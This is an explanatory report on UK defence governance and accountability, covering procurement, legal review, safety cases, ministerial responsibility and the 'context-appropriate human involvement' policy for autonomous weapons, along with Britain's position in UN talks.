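# Governance and accountability for UK weapon systems, and how they apply to autonomous weapons

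## How is a British weapon governed from purchase to use, and what makes a weapon autonomous?

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention after someone has activated it. The UK government has not adopted that definition, and Parliament has passed no statute on such weapons. Britain governs them through the same arrangements as other weapons. The Ministry of Defence (MOD), the department that buys weapons and directs the armed forces, approves the purchase of a weapon and checks that it complies with international law and is safe enough to use. Military commanders then control its use, and ministers answer to Parliament for the result. In 2024 the MOD added a policy on artificial intelligence (AI) to these arrangements.

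### Who runs defence

The Secretary of State for Defence, or Defence Secretary, has overall responsibility for the department and chairs the Defence Board, its highest committee. Below the minister, four people known as the "Quad" each lead one of the department's four Areas. The Ministry of Defence's *Accounting Officer System Statement* (2026) gives their roles:

- The Permanent Secretary, the department's senior civil servant, leads the Department of State, which handles policy, strategy and finance. As Principal Accounting Officer, the Permanent Secretary is also personally accountable to Parliament for how the MOD uses its money.
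- The Chief of the Defence Staff, the UK's most senior military officer, leads the Military Strategic Headquarters and the armed forces.
- The National Armaments Director buys equipment and supports it in service.
- The Chief of Defence Nuclear looks after the nuclear deterrent, which has its own ring-fenced money and its own board.

This structure dates from reforms that took effect on 31 March 2025. They made the MOD's older guide, *How Defence Works*, obsolete, and many published accounts of British procurement still describe the department before the reforms. The reforms also gave the Chief of the Defence Staff formal command of the heads of the Navy, Army and Air Force for the first time, according to *Defence reform*, a study outline from the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor.

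The Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial appointment* (2026) records that Dan Jarvis became Defence Secretary on 11 June 2026, when John Healey left the government. *UK Government makes history with new Defence Secretary* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the UK changed both its Prime Minister and its Defence Secretary the following month. Wes Streeting was Defence Secretary at the start of December. Despite the changes in June and July, the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026), dated 1 September, lists the same four Areas and leaders. An October notice from the Ministry of Defence names Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton as Chief of the Defence Staff and Rupert Pearce as National Armaments Director. Jeremy Pocklington gave evidence to the House of Commons Defence Committee as Permanent Secretary in March 2026.

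The duty to answer for a weapon in Parliament passes from one minister to the next with the office. Because a weapon can take years to buy, the minister who answers for it will often not be the one who approved it.

### One missile, from requirement to inquiry

The first step in buying a weapon, such as a new missile for the Army, is deciding that the armed forces need it. Since the reforms, that decision belongs to the Chief of the Defence Staff, and the National Armaments Director's group exists to help supply what the Chief decides is needed. Lester (2026), in *Defence Reform*, counts this among the most significant of the changes and describes it as an effort still in progress.

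The Investment Approvals Committee then makes major spending decisions for the Ministry of Defence (MOD). The Permanent Secretary formally chairs it, but the Director General Finance normally chairs and decides on the Permanent Secretary's behalf. Cheaper purchases go to the senior finance officer of the Area concerned. For the most expensive or contentious projects, the committee only makes a recommendation to ministers and the Treasury. The MOD weighs complexity, risk and novelty as well as price, so a fairly cheap missile that chose its own targets could plausibly go up to ministers.

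Once the project is approved, the National Armaments Director's group buys the missile, mostly through the agency Defence Equipment and Support. A Senior Responsible Owner, the named official or officer accountable for delivering the programme, controls it day to day, but only commercial staff with the right delegated authority may sign the contract. Ministers want a faster process. On 1 December 2026, Streeting promised to replace a "complacent peacetime model" of procurement, according to The Straits Times' *Britain vows more agile military procurement as seeks private finance* (2026).

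MOD lawyers examine the missile while the project team is developing or buying it. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges the UK to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The lawyers assess the weapon and its expected uses, but not particular attacks, which come later and are someone else's responsibility.

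Alongside this process, the project team builds a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the missile is safe enough for a stated use. The team must reduce risk until the cost of any further measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The remaining risk must also be "tolerable", which the Ministry of Defence (MOD) explains as a risk that society will live with for the sake of certain benefits. For high-risk activities, the MOD can appoint duty holders, named people who are personally accountable for keeping a risk to life tolerable. The Defence Safety Authority, a regulator inside the MOD but outside the chain that manages safety, writes the safety regulations and checks that the rest of the department follows them.

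The Army, under the Chief of the General Staff, brings the missile into service. Crews need training, and those doing safety-critical work need formal authorisation. If the MOD has applied its duty-holding arrangements, a Senior Duty Holder must ensure there is a safe system of work with the resources it needs.

Military commanders decide whether to fire the missile at an enemy. They work under rules of engagement, orders that set when, where and how forces may use force. Breeze (2023) explains in *Written evidence submitted to UK Parliament Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee* that these rules put international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, into practical form and can be stricter than the law itself. Within those rules, a target engagement authority, the person empowered to approve an attack on a given target, decides whether to strike. Much of the MOD's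 corporate governance, including the committees that approved the missile, has no part in these decisions. The Defence Board handles the full range of defence business except the conduct of operations, and the government's internal auditors may examine almost anything in the MOD except military operations.

The Defence Safety Authority investigates accidents. Its Director General reports to the department's senior safety committee on accidents and on service inquiries, the armed forces' formal investigations into serious events. If investigators suspect a crime, the service police take the case, and the Service Prosecuting Authority, which is independent of the military chain of command, decides whether to prosecute.

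These stages overlap a good deal in practice. The MOD maintains a safety case for as long as the weapon is in use, and it requires legal advice on AI projects at the start and at any relevant later stage.

### Having the duty, having to answer, facing the consequences

Responsibility, accountability and liability are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Responsibility is having a duty, such as an engineer's duty to test the missile's seeker. Accountability is having to answer, to someone entitled to ask, for how a duty was carried out. Liability is facing legal consequences, such as a conviction or an order to pay damages.

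One person can have any of these without the others. The Defence Secretary is accountable to Parliament for safety across the MOD, but does not become criminally liable just because a gunner was careless. The engineer may never have to explain anything to Parliament. A soldier who decides to attack can face all three at once, and Breeze notes that IHL allows individual criminal responsibility for grave breaches. The MOD does not use the terms consistently. Its safety operating model gives the Senior Duty Holder "senior accountability" for an activity in one passage and calls the same person "personally responsible" for its safe system of work in another. This matters little for an ordinary missile, because the same few people tend to have the duty, answer for how it was carried out and face any court case. It matters more for a weapon that picks its own target, because these may be different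 people.

The source of a duty also affects what happens when someone breaks it. Some duties are law, including those in the Geneva Conventions and the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and breaking them can lead to a court case. Some safety legislation does not apply to defence, however. In those cases the MOD undertakes to achieve results as good as the statute would require, so far as is reasonably practicable.

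Other duties come from policy, most of which the MOD publishes in Joint Service Publications (JSPs). These bind the department and the armed forces but are not law. JSP 936, the AI policy, applies most directly to autonomous weapons. In Part 1, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks recommended good practice. The compulsory requirements are less strict than they appear, because a covering note describes the policy as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. The Defence Safety Authority's regulations are stricter, since nobody may depart from them without a formal waiver or exemption, but they also come from inside the department.

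Ministerial responsibility, the rule that ministers answer to Parliament for what their departments do, is a political convention. A minister who answers badly may lose the job, but courts do not enforce the rule. Most of what Britain has written specifically about AI in weapons is policy, which a Defence Secretary could rewrite without a vote in Parliament.

### Autonomy belongs to functions

Weapons are hard to sort into autonomous and ordinary ones because the same weapon can perform some functions by itself and others only on command. A drone can take off, hold its course and land by itself while a person picks every target. The important question for governance is who or what selects the target, and who or what engages it.

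On that test there are roughly three arrangements. In a remotely operated weapon, a person at a distance selects and engages the target. For example, a crew on the ground chooses the target for the RAF's Protector drone and releases the weapon. In a supervised weapon, the machine selects and engages the target while a person watches and can stop it. In the third, the machine selects and engages the target and nobody can step in.

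The Ministry of Defence (MOD) uses a finer scale with five levels, which Breeze lists as human operated, operator assisted, task autonomy, conditional autonomy and highly autonomous. In JSP 936, the MOD also separates autonomous systems from automated ones. An autonomous system takes a high-level goal from a person and can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight, while an automated system performs only pre-programmed actions. Whether a system uses AI is a separate question from whether it is an autonomous weapon. The policy covers AI that is not a weapon, such as language models for human resources work, and a weapon can fire by itself on fixed rules without having learned anything from data.

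Britain has had weapons with automatic modes for decades. The clearest example is Phalanx, a radar-guided 20mm gun on Royal Navy and Royal Fleet Auxiliary ships. The Royal Navy (2023) calls it the penultimate line of defence for much of the fleet against missiles, aircraft and fast boats. The Ministry of Defence's *More Phalanx systems for Royal Navy* describes it as "fully automatic" but working under a trained operator. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the gun automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages a target, then assesses whether it has destroyed it. The operator puts the gun into that mode and can halt it, but an incoming missile leaves too few seconds for a person to approve each burst.

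Phalanx has two degrees of autonomy, depending on the target. In 2004 the U.S. Navy described the upgraded version, the Block 1B, as engaging missiles and aircraft automatically but keeping a person in the loop against small fast boats and helicopters. Breeze places Phalanx at the bottom of the MOD's scale, as human operated or operator assisted, reasoning that a person decides or authorises. That fits the mode for small boats better than the mode for missiles.

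RAF aircraft carry Brimstone, a missile for use against armoured vehicles on land. In its area-search mode, the crew choose the type of target and the area to search, which they set before launch. The missile's radar seeker then finds a vehicle whose radar return matches a stored pattern. In this mode, Brimstone comes close to being an autonomous weapon in the sense used at the start of this section, although the flight is short and the crew may have seen the tanks shortly beforehand. Later versions added laser guidance, which lets someone mark a chosen vehicle for the missile to hit, and a Brimstone fired this way is not autonomous.

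Supervision is also a weaker safeguard if the supervisor has no independent view of the target. In 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down an RAF Tornado after misidentifying it as an enemy. The people in command could have intervened, but Breeze concludes that they relied on the system's output and did not question it.

### A fictional munition

An invented loitering munition helps illustrate the later problems. This is a small armed aircraft that circles over an area and destroys itself by diving into its target. An Army operator marks out a search area on a map and launches the munition. Its camera sends images to a classifier, which is software trained on thousands of labelled pictures to sort new images into categories. When the classifier labels a vehicle as a tank, the munition dives at it without anyone confirming the target first.

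People still choose the area and the time of launch, and other people, perhaps years earlier, chose the training pictures and the confidence score the classifier must reach before it labels a shape as a tank. But no person chooses the particular vehicle the weapon attacks. The same airframe becomes a supervised weapon if it has a video link and an operator with time to call off the dive.

The munition is autonomous under the working definition, and it also falls under the MOD's AI policy because its classifier learned from data. It is less clear whether the MOD would call it autonomous, since diving at whatever looks like a tank could count as a pre-programmed action, and the UK's choice of definition is in dispute. Phalanx mostly fires at fast objects over open water, but this munition may fly over a road with farm tractors on it, and a tractor under a tarpaulin can look much like a tank.

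## What human role does UK policy require when a weapon selects its own targets?

UK policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. It does not require a person to approve each target or watch the weapon while it searches. Setting the search area, the type of target and the running time before launch can be enough, and the MOD decides this case by case. This standard dates from 2022. Before then, Britain relied mainly on a promise not to develop "fully autonomous" weapons, which the government was still repeating in 2024.

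### From "higher-level intent" to "human involvement"

In 2011 the MOD published a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft that set a very high bar for autonomy. An autonomous system had to be capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing a course of action without depending on human oversight. The academic Christian Enemark quotes this wording as the UK's definition in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*. Understanding intent is much harder than following an instruction. Soldiers ordered to hold a bridge know why it matters, so if the enemy starts crossing upstream, they can work out what their commander would want. The MOD also suggested that an autonomous system would in effect be self-aware. Under this definition, a missile that picked out a tank by matching a stored pattern was only automated.

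The MOD kept this test in 2017 in Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, a guide to unmanned aircraft that it has since withdrawn. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* records that the guide defined "fully autonomous weapon systems" as machines that could understand higher-level intent. In it, the MOD said that the UK had no such weapons and did not intend to develop them, and that they did not yet exist and might never exist. The pledge therefore covered only weapons that the MOD believed did not exist, and left Britain free to buy weapons that found and struck targets by themselves, as long as their software could not understand a commander's intent.

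In June 2022, the MOD replaced its attempt to describe a forbidden machine with a condition for every weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. Its policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, required human involvement in such weapons. Some weapons that Britain already owns do all three, including Brimstone in its area-search mode. The MOD gave real-time supervision and operating limits set beforehand as examples of involvement that could meet the condition. It also wanted human involvement throughout a weapon's life, from design to use. On this view, an engineer who chooses a classifier's training images supplies some of that involvement.

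Ministers also kept the old pledge. In 2023 an MP asked James Cartlidge, then a defence minister, to agree that weapons should always be under direct human control and never operate autonomously. In his reply, reported by Forces News, Cartlidge restated the 2022 standard and the pledge on "fully autonomous" weapons but did not promise direct human control.

A year later, in 2024, the government redefined the fully autonomous weapons it had pledged not to develop. The United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* defines these as weapons that "operate without context-appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility and accountability. The passage, quoted in the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, also urges every other state not to develop or deploy them. This definition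 no longer depends on whether a machine understands intent, which makes it more relevant to real weapons. But it also makes the pledge circular, because Britain is promising not to develop weapons that lack the context-appropriate human involvement it requires in the weapons it develops. Whether either commitment rules out a particular weapon depends on what "context-appropriate" means.

A minister promised "further elaboration" of the concept in an undated parliamentary answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons*. The MOD stated in JSP 936, its AI policy of November 2024, that it achieves meaningful human control through context-appropriate human involvement. Campaigners for a treaty have long used "meaningful human control" for a more demanding standard, under which a person has enough control to be responsible for what the weapon does. That standard could have served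 as a second test, allowing officials to find a weapon's human involvement normal for its context but too limited to be meaningful. The MOD's wording leaves little room for that finding because it treats appropriate involvement as the means of achieving meaningful control.

### Why the government will not define an autonomous weapon

The definition of an autonomous weapon determines how many weapons a promise covers. Enemark pointed out to the House of Lords inquiry into AI in weapons that a broad definition, like the one the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adopted in 2021, covers some systems that already exist. The British definition seemed to cover only weapons controlled by some highly sophisticated future AI.

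The Army could buy ten thousand of the fictional loitering munitions, which dive at whatever their classifier labels as a tank, and under the 2017 definition a minister could still truthfully tell Parliament that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. An MP who took those words in their ordinary sense might conclude that a person chose every target. Watts observes that people tend to define autonomy in ways that suit their own interests, and a defence ministry that wants to avoid restricting its future choices clearly benefits from a narrow definition.

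In December 2023 the Lords committee asked the government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons, one that officials could apply to an actual weapon. It suggested calling a weapon fully autonomous if, once activated, it could identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further interaction with an operator. The committee thought the lack of a definition was making it harder for Britain to form policy and take a full part in international talks. Enemark had similarly described the government, in oral evidence to the committee, as awkward about the term "autonomous weapons systems" and as something of an international outlier in defining it.

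In February 2024 the government refused to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons, mainly because many people in the international debate wanted to use any such definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain types of system. The government regarded that as a threat to UK defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine.

That worry has some basis. A definition based on what a weapon does would cover Phalanx, the gun that has protected British warships for decades, and a careless treaty could ban everything the definition covered. But a state can define a class of weapons without committing to ban it. Since 2012, the US Department of Defense has defined autonomous weapons by their ability to select and engage targets, and it has continued to develop them. American diplomats were still opposing a binding agreement in November 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries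 agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

In February 2026, the MOD's *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* described autonomous systems as those that sense, decide and act "with some degree of independent decision making". The loitering munition would easily meet that description. It seems odd that the MOD used this broad definition when it asked companies which rules were slowing them down, but has none for its statements to Parliament about which weapons it will not build.

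### The pressure for change in 2026

At the end of May 2026, Al Carns, Armed Forces Minister in Keir Starmer's government, spoke to the Financial Times after a drone industry summit in Riga. He said he wanted a human in the loop but also the ability to "take the human out of the loop when required", because Britain's adversaries would not care about having one. The newspaper reported that ministers were re-examining whether people must always choose targets, and that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional.

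Carns said these views were consistent with government policy, which seems right given the policy's wording. A human "in the loop" usually means someone who approves each attack, and the 2022 standard has never required that. Carns also mentioned existing British missiles that can fly forward, identify targets and strike them. It is less clear what the unnamed officials wanted. They may have meant that real-time supervision should be optional, which is already the case. If they meant that a weapon could operate without any human involvement, the MOD would have to abandon the 2022 standard and contradict what the government told the UN in 2024. Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that removing people from targeting decisions could put significant pressure on the legal rules about responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians.

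Some evidence supports the argument about adversaries. According to the Financial Times, Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can find and strike infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment. Russia may be using Lancet drones in a similar way, though outsiders don't know how much humans are involved. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) describes a fully autonomous Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in the war. That case supports Carns's prediction about how adversaries will behave, but the civilian deaths are a reason not to copy them.

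The Financial Times also mentioned a government review of the rules on uncrewed and autonomous systems. The Ministry of Defence's call for evidence, published on 20 February 2026, mainly covers safety and operational regulations, from development and testing through to deployment. The Ministry asks companies where complying with regulation takes unreasonable time or money and what makes testing difficult. None of the questions is about whether a person should choose or approve targets. The Ministry of Defence's *Review of MOD legislation governing autonomous systems* (2026) connects the exercise to a government-wide target of cutting the administrative cost of regulation to business by 25%.

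The review could still affect the human role indirectly. The MOD invited examples of any "process, policy or regulation" that adds time or cost, so companies could complain about the AI policy too. The call for evidence closed on 13 March. On 8 July Luke Pollard, Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry, told MPs that the MOD was committed to easing the burden on industry, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK reviewing rules that slow drone testing MPs told*. Pollard announced no findings, but said a bill then before Parliament contained "sandbox" measures, which let developers test products under relaxed rules while a regulator watches.

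Andy Burnham's government, which took office that month, has moved quickly to acquire military AI. War on the Rocks reports that Burnham signed an agreement in August to train British military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy in September. The Defence Investment Plan, which the government inherited, allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. The standard for the human role has not changed. UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* reported in December that Pollard had repeated in a written answer that Britain would use autonomous weapons with context-appropriate human involvement, and that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force.

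### Could any weapon fail the standard?

Ministers, MOD staff and the armed forces decide whether human involvement is appropriate, and they do not need agreement from anyone outside government. A project team designs the human role, officials and lawyers examine it during the approvals that JSP 936 requires, and a commander can make it stricter for a particular operation.

Suppose an Army operator sets its loitering munition to search two square kilometres of empty steppe for ten minutes and then crash harmlessly. A reconnaissance aircraft has just seen a column of tanks there, so the operator has good reason to think that anything shaped like a tank will be one. Most people who accept any autonomous weapons would probably accept this use.

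If the operator instead sends the same munition over a farming district for six hours, tractors come and go, and what the operator knew at launch is soon out of date. This looks like too little human involvement, but the standard sets no specific limit on the search's area or duration. One officer could justify going ahead by arguing that the Army had set the classifier's confidence score very high, or that the farmers had probably fled. Another could refuse on the same facts, and both could claim to be following the policy.

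A weapon would clearly fail the new standard if a commander told it only to stop an enemy advance and left it to choose where to search and what to attack, because no person would have set its limits. This is the only kind of weapon that the standard certainly forbids, and Britain had already promised not to build something very similar, the machine that understands "higher-level intent" in its 2011 and 2017 doctrine.

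Critics can fairly conclude that the standard sets no limit of its own. They can add that the flight over the farming district might well be unlawful anyway, because international humanitarian law (IHL) requires an attacker to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. If the standard forbids only what the law already forbids, it restates the law in vaguer terms.

The MOD's best argument against a fixed rule is that it would be wrong in too many cases. A witness told a parliamentary committee, in published evidence, that hypersonic missiles arrive too fast for anyone to be in the loop, so a modern defence has to rely on systems that identify threats for themselves. If a person had to approve every shot, a ship's crew would be defenceless against these missiles, but a rule loose enough to protect the ship would be reckless over a town. The MOD similarly warned in its 2022 policy that real-time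 supervision could unnecessarily constrain some weapons.

This is a convincing case for varying the human role, but not against setting a minimum. The MOD could allow fully automatic fire at incoming missiles and still limit how long a weapon may search over places where civilians live, or require a working recall command for any weapon that stays in the air beyond a few minutes. It could revise such limits as the technology improves. At present it asks the people who want a weapon, and their colleagues, to judge each case without a published threshold.

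Limits chosen before launch also work only if the weapon can stay within them. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones accidentally hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. According to the Financial Times, the Latvian military discussed a theory that the drones, on their way to a Russian oil facility, had locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, possibly after jamming disrupted them. If so, people had chosen a proper target, but the drones attacked a different one.

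The standard still has some use because it requires the MOD to think about the human role while engineers can still change the design, which IHL alone does little to prompt. Enemark, though critical of the government's definitions, thought that it had made a good start and that other countries might adopt the idea of context-appropriate involvement. Much would depend on working out what that involvement means in practice. An international agreement could help with this, and since November 2026 Britain has been committed to helping draft one.

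### Britain's position at the UN

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

For years Britain held that no new law was needed. After a CCW conference in December 2021, the MOD told Parliament that it did not support calls for a binding instrument, because IHL already gave a "robust, principle-based framework" for developing and using weapons (Parallel Parliament). In 2022 Britain joined the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea in proposing principles and good practices (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*).

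The next year these countries and Poland proposed draft articles, which looked more like a treaty but took their prohibitions from existing IHL. For instance, the articles would have banned inherently indiscriminate autonomous weapons, which no state may lawfully use anyway. They also listed ways to keep other autonomous weapons within the law, such as limiting the types of target and the duration and area of an operation. Britain has therefore already accepted, at least in principle, the kinds of limit that its own standard leaves open. A different group, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, proposed a full protocol that year, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

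Labour came to power in July 2024 with a more ambitious promise, to lead moves at the UN to negotiate new rules. Article 36 (2024), a British campaign group, reminded the new Defence Secretary of that pledge. In office the government was more cautious. It did vote with 161 other states for a General Assembly committee resolution on autonomous weapons that November, as Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2024) records. But when 42 states declared in September 2025 that the CCW's draft text was ready for formal negotiation, Britain did not join them, although France, Germany and 12 other NATO members did. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* criticised the government for not joining a move to negotiate in the forum it preferred. Two months later Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, defended that forum, saying that agreement by consensus would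 have the most meaningful impact, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

The CCW's group of governmental experts adopted its "elements of an instrument" by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the text's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. It also reports that, after pressure from states including Russia and the United States, the final text lost earlier drafts' references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

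The experts did agree to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target, with loss of life, without its human operator stepping in. This is close to the definition that the Lords committee proposed and the government rejected. The description does not bind Britain or change MOD policy, but Britain could have blocked the text and did not, which weakens the argument that agreeing on a definition would be dangerous.

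In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts of the description covered only "functionally integrated" components, whereas the final wording covers anything "operating together". A network might use one sensor to find a target today and another tomorrow. If being able to contribute is enough, a sensor that is not a weapon could count as part of one and might then need a legal review. The description also mentions loss of life, which leaves it unclear for Britain whether it covers Phalanx, which kills nobody when it shoots down a missile but can also fire automatically at crewed aircraft.

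In October, a General Assembly committee voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call on CCW members to negotiate rules. allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The CCW's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to spend two years developing an instrument and then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate".

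Britain joined this consensus. According to UA.News's summary of his written answer, Pollard described the task as considering how existing IHL applies, what measures would put it into practice, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. Britain has moved since 2021, when it rejected a binding instrument outright, but it is hard to tell how far. The mandate's wording does not commit anyone to a binding treaty, and the United States and Russia accepted it while opposing one.

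### What a binding protocol would change

If states turned the September elements into a protocol with few changes, Britain would probably not have to give up any weapon it has now. It would accept a duty of human control and judgment, which its policy already states, and restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with IHL, which it is already forbidden to use. The main difference is that a Defence Secretary, who can rewrite the 2022 standard at will, could not rewrite a treaty, and other governments could accuse Britain of breaking it.

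Stronger rules would have more effect. *Artificial intelligence and international security*, from the research institute SIPRI, describes growing support for a two-tier approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and limit the rest. The ICRC (2026) wants the ban to include autonomous weapons that target people directly. It would allow the others to attack only "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves, such as tanks, but not a bridge or lorry that an army is using. Under those rules Britain could still use Brimstone against tanks, but it could not buy a drone that targeted infantry by itself, as the Saker Scout can, even if the MOD considered the level of human involvement appropriate.

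Before ratifying a protocol, the government would have to lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. Parliament does not have to debate the treaty or vote on it. If the House of Commons resolves within that time that the government should not ratify, ministers who still want to must explain why and wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons can then object again, so it could block ratification indefinitely. The House of Lords can object too, but ministers can override it by making a statement. Neither House can force the government to ratify.

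Ratification alone would not make the protocol part of domestic law. When Britain joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, Parliament passed Acts that made it a crime to use or possess these weapons. It might do the same for any autonomous weapons that the protocol banned outright. The government could carry out a general duty of human control through military orders and MOD policy, without a new statute.

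None of this will happen soon, because the experts have until late 2028 to finish their work and a CCW protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it. Britain may also be slow to ratify it. In 2003, states adopted Protocol V, on unexploded munitions left behind after wars, but the United Kingdom (2024) reported that its ratification took effect on 13 November 2024.

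## Who decides to buy a weapon, and who answers for the purchase?

Several people and bodies share the decision to buy a British weapon. The Chief of the Defence Staff decides what the armed forces need, the Investment Approvals Committee approves most major spending, and ministers and the Treasury decide on the largest purchases. The Permanent Secretary answers to Parliament for the money, and a Senior Responsible Owner (SRO) answers for delivery. Each approval covers a particular product at a particular price. This suits a missile better than a weapon whose software keeps changing after the purchase, or one so cheap that the decision to buy it may never reach ministers.

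### From requirement to approval

Jeremy Pocklington, the Permanent Secretary, told the House of Commons Defence Committee in March 2026 that the Chief's headquarters acts as the "capability sponsor", which means it sets out the effects it wants. For the fictional loitering munition, headquarters might ask for a way to destroy tanks 30 kilometres behind the front. It would not have to ask for an autonomous weapon, but engineers might suggest one later because the enemy can jam the radio link that a human operator needs.

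The project team then writes a business case covering the need for the weapon, the alternatives, the cost and the delivery plan. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Investment Approvals Committee deals with most cases in writing and meets once a month to consider the hardest. Its members include the National Armaments Director, the department's commercial head and the officer in charge of developing the future force. The Chief Scientific Adviser and the Chief Information Officer also sit on it, and are probably the best placed to question a supplier's claims about a classifier.

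A letter of delegation from the Permanent Secretary sets the limit below which each Area's senior finance officer can approve spending without the committee.

At the other end of the scale, the Treasury must approve any programme whose cost reaches a set limit. Eagle (2025), in *Defence*, a written answer to Parliament from the procurement minister of the time, listed the limits as of April 2025:

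| Type of programme | Cost at which the Treasury must approve |
|---|---|
| Equipment or services | £1 billion of capital spending, or £800 million of resource (day-to-day) spending |
| Information and communications technology | £250 million of either |
| Infrastructure | £100 million of either |
| Defence nuclear programmes | £1 billion |

The MOD itself approves everything below these limits. It sent 39 business cases to the Treasury between July 2024 and early April 2025. The limits apply to whole-life cost, which HM Treasury's *Treasury Approvals Process guidance* (2026) defines as the cost from the start of a project to its decommissioning. A programme that starts below the limit also needs Treasury approval if its cost later rises above it, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury approvals process for projects and programmes*.

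### Answering for the money and for delivery

As Accounting Officer, the Permanent Secretary is personally responsible for checking that each spending proposal meets four standards: the law and Parliament allow the spending (regularity), officials have handled it properly (propriety), it offers value for money, and it is feasible. If a minister wants to make a purchase that fails any of these standards, the Permanent Secretary asks the minister for a written direction, and the minister takes responsibility for the decision.

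The approvals committee exists partly to support this judgement. The National Audit Office's *MoD investment approval process* (2013) describes a good approvals process as a key control that reassures the Accounting Officer and gives the Treasury confidence to let the MOD decide for itself. Since June 2026, the MOD has also promised to start work on a new capability only once the Accounting Officer judges that it is affordable and deliverable within the whole defence budget. For years before that, the department had started more projects than it could pay for.

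The SRO answers for whether one programme stays within budget, arrives on time and does what the armed forces asked for. The Accounting Officer formally appoints SROs, and independent reviewers report to the SROs on their programmes' progress. MPs can directly question the SROs of the government's largest and riskiest projects. There are about 100 of these projects, and 20 belong to the MOD.

Suppose the loitering munition arrives two years late at twice the price. The SRO would have to explain the delay, and the Accounting Officer would have to explain why it was still worth buying. If it arrives on time and within budget but then destroys a tractor, both might have good answers to everything they would normally be asked in those roles. The SRO would still have to show that the programme had obtained its legal, safety and AI approvals, but neither the SRO nor the Accounting Officer decides,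 as part of procurement, whether a machine should pick the target.

### CADMID and its successors

Since the late 1990s, the MOD has organised purchases around a cycle called CADMID, after the initials of its six stages:

- **Concept.** Staff work out what the armed forces need and which kinds of equipment might provide it.
- **Assessment.** The project team compares the options, studies the technical risks and narrows the choice, usually with help from industry.
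- **Demonstration.** The chosen supplier develops the design and proves that it works.
- **Manufacture.** The supplier builds the equipment, and the MOD tests it and accepts delivery.
- **In-service.** The armed forces use the equipment, while the MOD and its contractors maintain and upgrade it.
- **Disposal.** The MOD sells, scraps or destroys it.

Traditionally there were two main approvals. "Initial Gate" came before assessment, and "Main Gate", which released most of the money, came before demonstration. This order makes sense for a ship, because funding should be agreed before construction starts. For the munition, the committee would be making its biggest decision before anyone had tested the finished classifier.

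CADMID was also slow. By the time the armed forces had everything they had asked for, the threat had often changed. In 2024 the Conservative government introduced the Integrated Procurement Model for new projects, leaving existing ones on the old model. It made "spiral development" the default, meaning the MOD would buy a basic version early and improve it repeatedly. The MOD argued that a force waiting for a perfect solution would probably get it too late. James Cartlidge, then the procurement minister, told the House of Commons that programmes would aim for a "minimum deployable capability", with default targets of three years for digital programmes and five for platforms such as vehicles, according to UK Parliament's record. Ministers would also get expert advice at the start of each major programme so that they could settle difficult policy questions before the SRO took over, according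 to Forces News. Whether a weapon should select its own targets seems to be one of those questions.

Labour then brought the equipment agency, the defence laboratory, the digital organisation and the commercial staff together in the National Armaments Director's group, formed in April 2025. Defence Online reports that the reform also merged eight procurement budgets into one under the Director. The group is now sorting purchases into portfolios so it can buy related equipment together. It launched the first, for "lethality", on 31 March 2026.

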